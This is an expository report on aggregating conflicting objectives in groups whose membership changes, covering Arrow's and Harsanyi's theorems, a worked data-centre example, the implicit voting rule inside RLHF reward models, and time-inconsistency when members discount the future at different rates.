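# Can a system of many actors with changing membership have a single fixed objective function?

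## What a global objective is and when a system counts as open

A global objective is a single function that scores outcomes for a group of actors as a whole. A group that has one can rank its options and aim for the best. In many groups, though, the participants change. Companies enter and leave a market, families move in and out of a town, and operators switch AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision) on and off. The question is whether one objective, written down in advance, can still be the right one to maximise after the participants have changed.

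Engineers face this question in ordinary systems. *Optimization and Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Deplano, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) mentions Bitcoin miners, who quit when rewards no longer justify the costs, and mobile robots that leave a team to recharge. *Optimization in Open Networks via Dual Averaging* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of volunteer computing, where a device belongs to the network only while its owner chooses to lend it.

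*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes teams of AI agents from societies of them. Its example of a team is a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together and have no purpose apart from the code. In a society, each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even where these conflict with the platform's aims. A team therefore starts with a global objective, while someone has to construct a society's from its members' many objectives.

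### Why people want one objective

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation as choosing, from a set of objects, one that scores at least as high as every other. This requires that any two objects be comparable and that somebody has stated the goal. The paper gives the example of a shopper who refuses to weigh apples against oranges. He can afford ten apples, five of each fruit, or one apple and nine oranges, and has no preference among these. He can rule out four apples and five oranges, because he can afford five of each, but optimisation can't help him choose among the remaining options. A council that wants both cheap housing and quiet streets has the same problem if it hasn't agreed how much of one to give up for the other.

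A score also helps people who will never get near the optimum. Most decisions are between two plans that aren't very good, and a common score lets the group work out which is less bad and by how much.

A global objective also matters for accountability. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, warns that without clear expectations and measures for the whole system, engineers can find it very difficult to assess its performance or assure users of what it can do. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) says that where no single customer pays for the whole system, there is no decision-maker to whom the total cost matters.

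These reasons for wanting an objective don't settle where it should come from. According to the *French Roadmap for Complex Systems 2008-2009 Edition* (2009), edited by Bourgine, Chavalarias and Perrier, institutions that govern a complex system must first define what they want, often from conflicting interests. When the system has several levels, even identifying the stakeholders is "a problem in itself".

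### Members, boundaries and openness

In this report, a member is an actor whose objective counts in the group's objective. It may be a person, a company, a community or an AI system. Being affected by the group does not by itself make an actor a member, so a neighbour kept awake by a factory's fans is a member only if her preference counts in the group's objective. The membership set, N_t, contains all members at time t. The boundary separates the actors and effects that count in the objective from those that do not.

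An open system is one whose membership changes while it operates, and a closed system is one that keeps the same members throughout. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how artificial agents predict one another, defines the terms slightly differently. In its closed systems, the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together, while in its open systems, agents may come and go at any time, without necessarily notifying the others. A constant number is too weak a test here, because replacing one member with another changes the membership without changing the number of members.

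Deplano and colleagues track changing membership with three sets. At each step, some members remain from the previous step (N_t ∩ N_{t−1}), some have just arrived (those in N_t but not N_{t−1}), and some are about to leave (those in N_t but not N_{t+1}). In one of their small examples, the membership changes from {a, b, c} to {a, b, c, d}, then to {b, c, d}, then to {e, f}, so everyone has been replaced after three steps.

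"Open" has other meanings in the literature. Carissimo and Korecki call a system open when it lacks precisely defined boundaries and variables outside the model influence what happens inside. This is one of their reasons for doubting that optimisation suits open social systems. A club with the same ten members for thirty years could be open in their sense. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on agents that must cope with changing teams, distinguishes agent openness, where agents join or leave, from task openness, where jobs appear or vanish, and from frame openness, where an agent's own goals, preferences or capabilities change. Only agent openness concerns the membership set, though frame openness can cause as many problems in a system with fixed membership.

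Openness can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) proposes measuring it by how much of the remaining system somebody must rework when a component joins or leaves. For example, a server that sends personalised information to its clients needs a new entry on its distribution lists for each new client. The same test can be applied to an objective by checking whether someone has to rewrite the formula when a new member arrives, or only give it one more input.

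### A data centre with three members

Suppose three members choose x, the number of hours per day that a shared data centre runs at full power. A residents' group wants 0 hours, the town council 2 and an AI company 10. Each member's loss is (x − ideal)², so being four hours off is four times as bad as being two hours off.

To turn three costs into one decision, the group needs an aggregation rule, which takes the members' objectives and returns a ranking, a score or a choice for the group. The rule here is to add the costs and prefer the option with the lowest total, which is the same as maximising the negative of the total. Such a rule can also multiply each member's objective by a weight before adding. All the weights here are 1. If the company's weight were 2, its cost would count twice and the best value of x would be 5.5.

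With equal weights, the total cost of option x for n members whose ideals have mean m is n(x − m)² plus a constant. Of any two options, the one nearer the mean therefore has the lower total cost, and the mean itself has the lowest. For ideals of 0, 2 and 10 hours, the mean is 4 hours, with a total cost of 56. If a manager ran the centre for 6 hours, the total cost would be 68, and the members could fault the manager for the difference.

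If the company leaves, the remaining ideals are 0 and 2, and the optimum is 1. If instead the company stays and a fourth member joins with an ideal of 20, the optimum is 8. The table gives the total cost of each of these three options under each membership set.

| Hours per day | Original three members | After the company leaves | After the fourth member joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 2 | 444 |
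| 4 | 56 | 20 | 312 |
| 8 | 104 | 100 | 248 |

Each column has a different winner, and the order of the options below the winner changes too, even though the rule and each member's preferences stayed the same. Deplano and colleagues observe that the solution also moves in networks of computing agents as agents come and go, even when every agent's own cost function stays the same. This is why an open system in general has no objective that is constant over time, as Hsieh and colleagues put it. Keeping the number of members constant would not have prevented the change. If the fourth member had replaced the company, there would still be three members, and the optimum would be about 7.3.

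Changes like these also disrupt accountability. A manager who kept the centre at 4 hours had a perfect record while the company was a member. The day after it left, the same 4 hours cost 20, when the lowest possible cost was 2. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (2020) points out that a system may also have to eliminate outdated information when the desired output depends on the agents now present. In the data centre, this means removing the 10 left over from the company.

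### Three things that could stay fixed

Whether the data centre has a "fixed objective" depends on which of three things the phrase means. A fixed ranking orders outcomes the same way whoever the members are. A fixed rule always aggregates its inputs the same way, but those inputs, and so the rankings, change with the members. A fixed procedure is a standing method for changing the rule or the membership. A group can have any one of these without the others.

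The data centre, as described, has a fixed rule but no fixed ranking. The group could instead keep its ranking fixed by changing the rule. When the fourth member joins, for example, it might raise the residents' weight from 1 to 5 and leave the other weights at 1. The weighted mean of 0, 2, 10 and 20 is then 32/8 = 4, and the group ranks every option exactly as it did before.

That trick fails once the company leaves, because no positive weights on 0 and 2 can produce an average of 4. The group could keep the old ranking by decree, but this would violate the Pareto principle, which holds that if every member prefers one outcome to another, so should the group. The original three members had a total cost of 68 at 2 hours and 56 at 4, so the old ranking puts 4 hours above 2, but both remaining members prefer 2. The group may have good reasons to overrule them, for example if the company built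 the centre on a promise of 4 hours, but it would then be keeping a promise and no longer adding up its members' objectives.

The Pareto principle is a weak requirement in other respects. All three original members prefer 10 hours to 12, so the group should too. But between 0 and 10, every change suits one member and hurts another, so the principle doesn't rank those options. The choice of 4 comes from the decision to add squared costs with equal weights.

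The rule and the ranking can both change while the procedure stays fixed. Suppose the data centre's charter allows two thirds of the members to change the formula, and somebody proposes adding plain distances instead of squared ones. The sum of distances is lowest at the middle ideal, which is 2. The residents gain, the council gets exactly what it wants, and the company loses, so the motion passes by two votes to one. The membership and the charter are the same as before, but the optimum has dropped from 4 to 2. Small groups have the opposite arrangement at least as often, in which everybody uses the same formula for years but nobody has agreed how to amend it, so the first serious quarrel is about procedure.

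### Systems with and without a central authority

Systems engineers call a system a "system of systems" when its components are useful systems in their own right. In Maier's definition, the components must be able to operate independently and must actually do so under their own management. He classifies such systems by their form of central control, which bears on who could hold a global objective.

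In a directed system, a central management runs the whole for specific purposes, and the components normally subordinate themselves to it. Most integrated air-defence networks are directed systems. A collaborative system has agreed central purposes, but its central organisation cannot compel anyone. Maier's example is the Internet, whose standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, cannot enforce what it publishes. A virtual system has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. The World Wide Web and national economies are virtual systems, and Maier writes that the Web's purposes change at the whim of its users.

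Dahmann and Baldwin (2008), describing American defence programmes, used a further category, the acknowledged system, which the US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) adopted the same year. An acknowledged system has recognised objectives, a designated manager and its own resources, while its components keep their own owners, objectives and funding. The manager has to negotiate changes, as in a collaborative system, and may not know of every component that affects the result. Most of the defence systems examined for the guide were of this type. The guide is now dated, and George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* describes a revision that began in 2025. SEBoK and an international standard still use the four types, with the caution that most real systems combine several types and that the combination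 may change over time. The Internet, for example, began as a directed system under a US government agency.

The classification does not mention changing membership, but it helps explain when such change matters. An air-defence network can lose half its radars and keep the same purpose, because its commanders set that purpose and it never depended on what the radar crews wanted. In this report's terms, the radars are components, not members. A fixed ranking is easy to keep when commanders set the purpose this way. The data centre is closer to the collaborative type. Its purpose consists of what its members want, so it changes when a member leaves. Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will overestimate their control over its purpose and operation.

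The answer of 4 hours depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail. Even if the same three members always stay, adding their costs assumes that the costs share a scale and that the members accept the weights. Their ideals of 0, 2 and 10 may change over time. Members may leave or arrive, so the rule has to work for any number of them, and the optimum may move again before the operators finish computing it. Some people affected by the decision may arrive only after the group makes it. The town may disagree about whether the village downstream counts as a member, or whether the company and its AI system count as one member or two. The chosen hours may cause the company to leave or the fourth member to join, and existing members may admit only newcomers who agree with them. The answer also assumes that the group needs a common objective to act together.

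## Combining conflicting objectives when the members are fixed

Suppose the data centre keeps the same three members permanently. They still want different things, and whether one objective can serve them depends largely on what information about their preferences the group can use. A majority vote uses only which of two options each member prefers.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The data centre has money for one of three improvements: quieter fans, a pipe that carries waste heat to the public swimming pool, or a second power line. The members rank these as follows.

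| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' group | Fans | Pipe | Power line |
| Town council | Pipe | Power line | Fans |
| AI company | Power line | Fans | Pipe |

The residents and the company prefer the fans to the pipe. The residents and the council prefer the pipe to the power line. The council and the company prefer the power line to the fans. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever improvement the group picks, there are two members who both prefer the same alternative. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the improvement.

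The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits this puzzle to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He wanted a rule that turns the members' rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever the members' rankings turn out to be. Allowing ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so for three members the rule needs an answer to 2,197 combinations.
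- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the group's ranking obeys the Pareto principle.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows in every case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if no member changes its view of two options relative to each other, the group's ranking of those two stays the same, whatever the members now think of other options.

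Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only social ordering. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each member ranks it, always produces a ranking but fails independence. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the three improvements tie at three points each. If the company then moves the fans above the power line, the fans have four points and the pipe still has three, though no member has changed how it ranks the fans against the pipe. The company could also have got this result by lying about its ranking, and the risk of such manipulation is one of the better reasons for wanting independence.

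Arrow's rules use only members' rankings of the options, not how strongly anybody prefers one option to another or how the strength of one member's preferences compares with another's. Arrow excluded that information because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Adding squared costs, as the data centre does when it sets its hours, uses that information, so his theorem doesn't rule it out.

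A group can also avoid this problem if its members' preferences aren't too varied. On the question of hours, each member has an ideal and likes an option less the further it lies from that ideal on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of members have such "single-peaked" preferences along one line, majority voting yields a proper ranking with the middle member's ideal at the top. The data centre would run for 2 hours, even if the company's ideal were 20 instead of 10. With an even number of members, majority voting isn't guaranteed to yield a proper ranking. The group can restore the guarantee by adding the ballot of an imaginary "phantom" voter, but somebody has to choose what goes on that ballot.

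Arrow held the members and the options fixed, but a real electorate changes from one election to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that his theorem still matters for a changing electorate, because if no good method exists for one fixed set of voters, presumably none exists for a series of different sets.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi obtained a positive result by using one more kind of information, the members' attitudes to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with little mathematics. The result relies on expected-utility theory, in which an actor has a number for each outcome, called its utility, and prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. These utilities are inferred from the actor's choices. For example,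 if the company's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0, and the company is indifferent between a middling outcome and a 60% chance of the best (with the worst otherwise), then the middling outcome has a utility of 0.6.

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each member's preferences over gambles fit expected-utility theory, and so do the group's. The third is Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

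U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant

These premises allow zero or negative weights. For the weights to be positive, the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

The proof for two members is short. Suppose the town can give the company any amount of tax rebate and the residents any amount of soundproofing. Write (a, s) for an outcome that the company values at a and the residents at s, and set the group's own scale so that (1, 1) scores 1 and (0, 0) scores 0. Compare an even chance of (a, s) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, s). Under both gambles the company has an even chance of a or 0, and the residents have an even chance of s or 0. Both members are indifferent, so the group must be too, which gives

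U(a, s) = U(a, 0) + U(0, s).

The company is also indifferent between a utility of a for certain and its best outcome with probability a, and the residents get 0 either way. So U(a, 0) is a times U(1, 0), and by the same reasoning U(0, s) is s times U(0, 1). If we write w for U(1, 0) and v for U(0, 1), the group's utility is wa + vs.

The weight w is the group's score for giving the company everything and the residents nothing, and the proof doesn't determine its value. A town with w = 0.4 and v = 0.6 would soundproof the houses if it could do only one of the two, while a town with the weights reversed would pay the rebate. Both satisfy Harsanyi's premises. The proof assumes that any rebate can be combined with any amount of soundproofing, an assumption that has no counterpart when all the members share the same hours. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without this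 assumption, but the mathematics is harder and the weights may not be unique.

In the data centre, a squared cost now has to describe a member's attitude to risk. A member with this cost is indifferent between being 4 hours from its ideal for certain and a 25% chance of being 8 hours from it (and otherwise getting its ideal), because 4² is a quarter of 8². If all three members are like this, Harsanyi's theorem permits equal weights, which put the optimum at 4 hours. It also permits doubling the company's weight, which moves the optimum to 5.5, or multiplying it by eight, which moves it to 8.2. Any value between 0 and 10 is optimal for some set of positive weights, and this is the same range that the Pareto principle left open.

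What the theorem does contribute is consistency. Three members have only two independent ratios of weights between them, and once the group has settled those, every other comparison follows, including comparisons between gambles. For a fixed group with agreed weights and stable preferences, a fixed ranking therefore exists. (Harsanyi took the list of members as given, and versions for varying populations need further premises.)

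Anyone who applies the theorem to AI has to get the weights from elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite it to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities, and take the weights as an input. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues think that the weights of different stakeholder groups should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. That moves the problem to the decision procedure, because the council would need some way to settle its own disagreements.

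One could try to derive equal weights from impartiality, by requiring that an outcome be equally good if two members swap levels of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this puts everybody on the same utility scale. But it requires that two members can be at the same level of well-being, and even then total utility may not measure total well-being because, as the economist Amartya Sen objected, Harsanyi's utilities reflect attitudes to risk. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2. The equal outcome then ranks higher, though total well-being is the same in both.

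Critics also dispute the premise that a group's preferences should follow expected-utility theory. Suppose a town has one vacant flat and two equally needy families. Many people would rather toss a coin than just give the flat to one family. Under expected-utility theory, the town can't prefer the toss, because both results are equally good and a gamble between them can't be better than either. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the theory for groups for similar reasons in 1967.

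Smaller departures from the premises still lead to weighted sums or something close to them. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes the Pareto conditions by a fixed margin and proves that the group's utility then lies within half that margin of some weighted sum. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow for members who cannot compare some options. They represent each such member by a set of utility functions and obtain a generalised weighted sum, with a set of aggregation rules instead of Harsanyi's single rule. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, require the group to respect agreement even when some members reserve judgment, and also obtain weighted sums.

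### Putting profit, satisfaction and reward on one scale

The weight on an objective has no meaning until the objective has a unit. If the company reports its profit in euros and the residents report their satisfaction from 1 to 10, the company's profit will largely determine the sum of the two figures, and reporting it in cents would multiply its influence by a hundred.

An AI system's trained reward has yet another kind of unit. In the usual method, a reward gap of 1 between two answers means that a randomly chosen human judge picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The gap depends on how predictable the judges' choices are, so careless judges with equally strong opinions would produce a smaller one.

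It is hard to compare how well off two people are, even though they have similar bodies and needs. Comparing a company with a person is harder, because there is no obvious level of profit at which the company is as well off as a resident who sleeps through the night.

The usual response is to rescale every member's numbers by a common rule. Choosing a rule amounts to choosing weights, as the data centre example shows. The table gives the best hours under different scales, with the rescaled numbers weighted equally.

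| Scale for each member's cost | What it treats as equal across members | Best hours |
|---|---|---|
| Squared hours from the ideal | The same distance from one's ideal | 4.0 |
| Best option 0, worst option 1, for 0 to 24 hours | The gap between one's best and worst options | 6.2 |
| Best option 0, worst option 1, for 0 to 12 hours | The same gap, over a shorter list of options | 4.5 |
| Cost divided by its standard deviation over 0 to 24 hours | The typical spread of one's costs | 6.5 |

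The best-to-worst scale favours the company because the company's ideal of 10 hours is near the middle of the 24-hour range. Its loss at its worst option is 196, while the residents' loss at theirs is 576. Each member's losses are divided by its largest loss, so the company gets almost three times the residents' weight. If a noise law bans running for more than 12 hours, which no member wanted, the optimum drops from 6.2 to 4.5. The members therefore have a reason to fight over which unwanted options stay on the list. Scaling by the standard deviation has the same weakness, and it also requires someone to decide how much weight each option gets in the calculation.

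Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several ways of measuring well-being directly, which show how much comparisons between people rely on what people have in common. Health economists ask how many years in one state are worth a year in a better one, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. They also ask how many people's small gains would match one person's large gain, which assumes that gains can be added across people, as the group is trying to justify. Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice and treats each step as equal across people, so more sensitive people count for more. Under that method, an AI system that distinguishes a thousand levels of reward might outweigh a street of residents. Measuring hormones or the firing of neurons gives no score for the company, which has neither.

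In the most general method, each member ranks changes, for example by judging whether going from 2 hours to 4 is a bigger loss than going from 4 to 6. A company or an AI system could do this. The rankings would give each member a consistent scale, but they wouldn't show how the company's unit compares with the residents'. When the members are of different kinds, somebody therefore has to choose the exchange rate between their units. The group can choose it openly, by negotiation or a vote, or leave it to whoever picks the units.

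### How preference training aggregates opinions

Developers of language models combine conflicting preferences on a large scale, often without treating this as a collective choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what is known about the voting rule implicit in this process.

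The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. When annotators disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise between their preferences. With enough data, and if each answer's score can be fitted independently, these scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

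At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its reward r, so answers with higher Borda scores must have higher rewards.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, so A's average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. This protects minorities from answers they detest but may also favour bland ones.

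Some developers treat the annotators' disagreement as noise and first replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice. That changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority, and A now wins. The decision about how to clean the data has changed whose preference prevails. An and Du (2026) mean this sort of effect when they call loss functions (the formulas that training minimises) implicit aggregation rules in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

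The Borda count's dependence on other options also carries over. Adding three paraphrases of A to the example, with annotators split evenly between A and its paraphrases, lowers B's average win rate to 52% and A's to 54%. A then overtakes B, although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce near-copies of their answers. One remedy described by Halpern and colleagues gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them, but somebody also has to choose how to measure closeness.

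A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it uses one set of parameters for all answers, including those outside its training data. As a result, it can violate even the Pareto principle. The survey reports a proof that, in some cases, the fitted model ranks one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other. The proof was for models that are linear in fixed features, and was later extended to richer ones. The violation occurs when fitting many other comparisons moves the parameters in a direction that reverses the ranking of the unanimous pair.

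Pairwise choices, like Arrow's rankings, also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The data show the same even split whether all the annotators are indifferent between two answers or half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Researchers measure the resulting loss by "distortion", the ratio of the best possible policy's average reward to the chosen policy's, in the worst case consistent with the data. Let η stand for how sharply annotators' choices follow their underlying rewards. For large η, the distortion of Borda-style training grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons, keeps distortion to about η/2. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can do appreciably better. These bounds assume that every annotator's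 rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is itself a decision about how to compare people.

Nash learning may choose a lottery over answers. In the cycle of fans, pipe and power line, it would give each a one-third chance, so none is treated as the group's favourite. Without a cycle, it can favour the most popular answer as completely as standard training does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers with support just above and just below one half, and shows that standard training and Nash learning both always give the more popular one. The paper proposes choosing each answer roughly in proportion to the size of the group that ranks it first. The exact shares can't always be recovered from pairwise data, so the proposed method estimates which shares are possible and stays close to those.

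### Whether any single score is acceptable

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that no single number should be the sole objective of an algorithm that deals with diverse people. They make an exception for simple jobs such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner. Otherwise, they propose that institutions set boundaries, react quickly when something goes wrong, and let trusted judges resolve conflicts case by case.

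Part of their argument is that people disagree about fairness. Some want the same rules for everyone and others want equal results, and the two generally conflict. They add that there are many Pareto optima, outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and that choosing among them is itself the question of fairness. Both points are right, but they repeat the problem that Harsanyi leaves the weights unspecified. They show that people will contest any weights, not that a group can do without them.

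Kloumann and Tygert also use a result from statistics. When estimating three or more unrelated averages, one can reduce the expected total squared error by letting each estimate depend on the others. They find it bizarre that a single score can be improved by mixing unrelated things. A utilitarian need not object, since the aim is to lower the total. But the total error can fall while the estimate that one member cares about gets worse.

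Their evidence about individuals is more damaging, because it bears on Harsanyi's first premise. In a modern version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 billion for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $2 billion to an 11% chance of $1 billion. No utilities fit both choices. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the values of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion, the first choice requires 0.11v₁ to be greater than 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀ and the second requires it to be smaller. These people have clear preferences that expected-utility theory can't represent, so allowing for incomplete preferences doesn't help. If an advocate of the theory calls these choices mistakes, the group is adding up corrected preferences instead of the ones its members have.

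Utilitarians reply that a group makes trade-offs even if it refuses to set weights. Harsanyi held that anyone whose choices satisfy his premises must act as if they compared people's utilities, even when they have too little evidence to compare them objectively. Suppose a judge declines to weigh the company against its neighbours and caps the data centre at 6 hours. If the residents and the council each have a weight of 1, a 6-hour cap is the best choice when the company's weight is 2.5. A 3-hour cap would imply a company weight of about 0.57.

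Any single ruling fits some set of weights, so finding weights that fit one ruling proves little. The weights matter when rulings differ. Suppose the judge allows 6 hours in summer and 3 in winter, though the members' costs are the same in both seasons. The residents' total cost is 36 + 9 = 45, the council's is 17 and the company's is 65. Allowing 4.5 hours in both seasons would lower every member's total, to 40.5, 12.5 and 60.5 respectively. Case-by-case judgment can therefore harm every member when it uses different implicit weights in like cases, and Kloumann and Tygert's proposal has no obvious protection against this.

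The reply is weaker against groups that refuse certain trade-offs. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, accept a single score only where goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade off. In their view, a helpful answer doesn't make up for a breach of someone's privacy. A group that ranks privacy above any amount of helpfulness rejects expected-utility theory's assumption that a small enough chance of a bad outcome is worth taking for a gain. But almost any use of personal data carries some chance of a breach, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid nearly all such uses. In practice the group will tolerate some level of risk, and setting that level means trading privacy against helpfulness.

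Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum cannot select some of the available compromises. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the residents and 0 to the company, another is worth 0 to the residents and 10 to the company, and a compromise is worth 4 to each. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and the better of the other two plans scores at least 5, so no weights will select the compromise, though many groups would. Another single score, such as the product of the two utilities, can select it, because the product is 16 for the compromise and 0 for the other plans.

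Harsanyi's premises rule out that product. Both members would rather toss a coin between the extreme plans, which is worth 5 to each on average, than take the compromise at 4. Under the Pareto principle, the group must therefore rank the coin toss above the compromise. Some philosophers reply that the principle should apply only to final outcomes, because one member has nothing after the toss.

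## Why a group's priorities shift over time even when its members stay

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a fixed group's objective is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The group can keep the same weights over time if its members discount the future equally and expect the same things to happen. If they differ on either point, fixed weights can lead the group to abandon its own plans or reject an agreement that every member wants.

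### Discount factors and time consistency

Most actors value a benefit more the sooner they get it. Economists usually describe this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which an actor multiplies a benefit's value for each period of waiting. An actor with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit of 10 at 9 if it comes next year, and at 8.1 if it comes the year after.

An actor is time consistent if it will still prefer today's plan when the time comes to carry it out. A single actor with a constant discount factor is time consistent, because a delay shrinks the value of all its later options by the same proportion.

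A reward is the number an actor assigns to what happens in one period. It is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and the current action. The residents' reward in the data centre example is Markovian, because it depends only on today's hours. If a noisy night bothered them more after a week of noisy nights, their reward would be Markovian only if the description of the current situation included a count of recent noisy nights.

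### Two consistent members and an inconsistent group

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that each day either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5 to its play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to its work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives could represent two motives in one person or two members of a group. Each has a weight of 1, and the group compares plans by total value.

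| Plan | Value to play | Value to work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the group faces the same choice with the same weights, so it again prefers to play for one day and then work. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

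Today, a day of play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and a day of work tomorrow is worth 0.27, so the group plans to work. When tomorrow arrives, the same day of play is worth 0.50 and the day of work 0.30, so the group prefers to play. Neither objective has changed. The preference reverses because the play objective discounts a day's delay by half, while the work objective discounts it by only a tenth.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

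Pitis proves that different discount factors cause this problem in general. He shows that no group preference can satisfy all of the following conditions if it depends only on the current situation and the plan from there on, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Each member's preferences, and the group's, must fit expected-utility theory and be time consistent. The group must also satisfy Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The method of combining preferences must work for whatever preferences the members have, including different discount factors, and must not give any member a weight of zero.

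The proof works out the same quantity in two ways. Take two plans that start with the same action and differ from tomorrow on. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which members 1 and 2 will prefer the first plan to the second when tomorrow comes. Today, each member discounts its own difference, and Harsanyi's theorem adds the results, so the group prefers the first plan by

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the members' discount factors. But if the group is time consistent, it can also add the members' differences as they will be tomorrow and discount the sum by a factor γ of its own, which gives

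γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two expressions must be equal for every such pair of plans. Mixing plans in a lottery can produce a pair where member 2 is indifferent between the plans and member 1 is not. For that pair, D₂ is zero, so γ must equal γ₁. For a pair where only member 1 is indifferent, γ must equal γ₂. The group's discount factor would therefore have to equal every member's at once, which in the example means both 0.5 and 0.9.

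If all the members have the same discount factor, there is no conflict and the fixed weighted sum works. Pitis notes that earlier research on combining objectives in reinforcement learning had assumed equal discount factors without justifying it. He raises the possibility that there is a correct discount factor, which the group could use in place of the members' own. That would remove the conflict, but it would override the members' preferences.

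### Weights that depend on history

The proof assumes that the weights are the same today and tomorrow. Pitis's repair lets them change by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every step. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights become 0.5 and 0.9 after one day, and 0.25 and 0.81 after two.

On the second day, the group scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 if it works from then on, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68 if it plays for one more day first. It therefore starts work as planned and keeps working, because play's weight continues to fall relative to work's. After ten days, play's weight is less than 0.3% of work's.

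The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because the value of a day of play to the group now depends on what came before. An agent that had to remember its whole history would soon face too many cases to handle. Pitis avoids this by describing the current situation with one extra number per member, which records how far that member's weight has moved. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) also gives each principal (a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) its own discount factor within a combined objective. It shows that an agent can compute its strategy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, as long as no two discount factors are too close together. This condition is presumably needed because nearly equal factors make the weights separate slowly, so the agent has to balance the members much further into the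 future.

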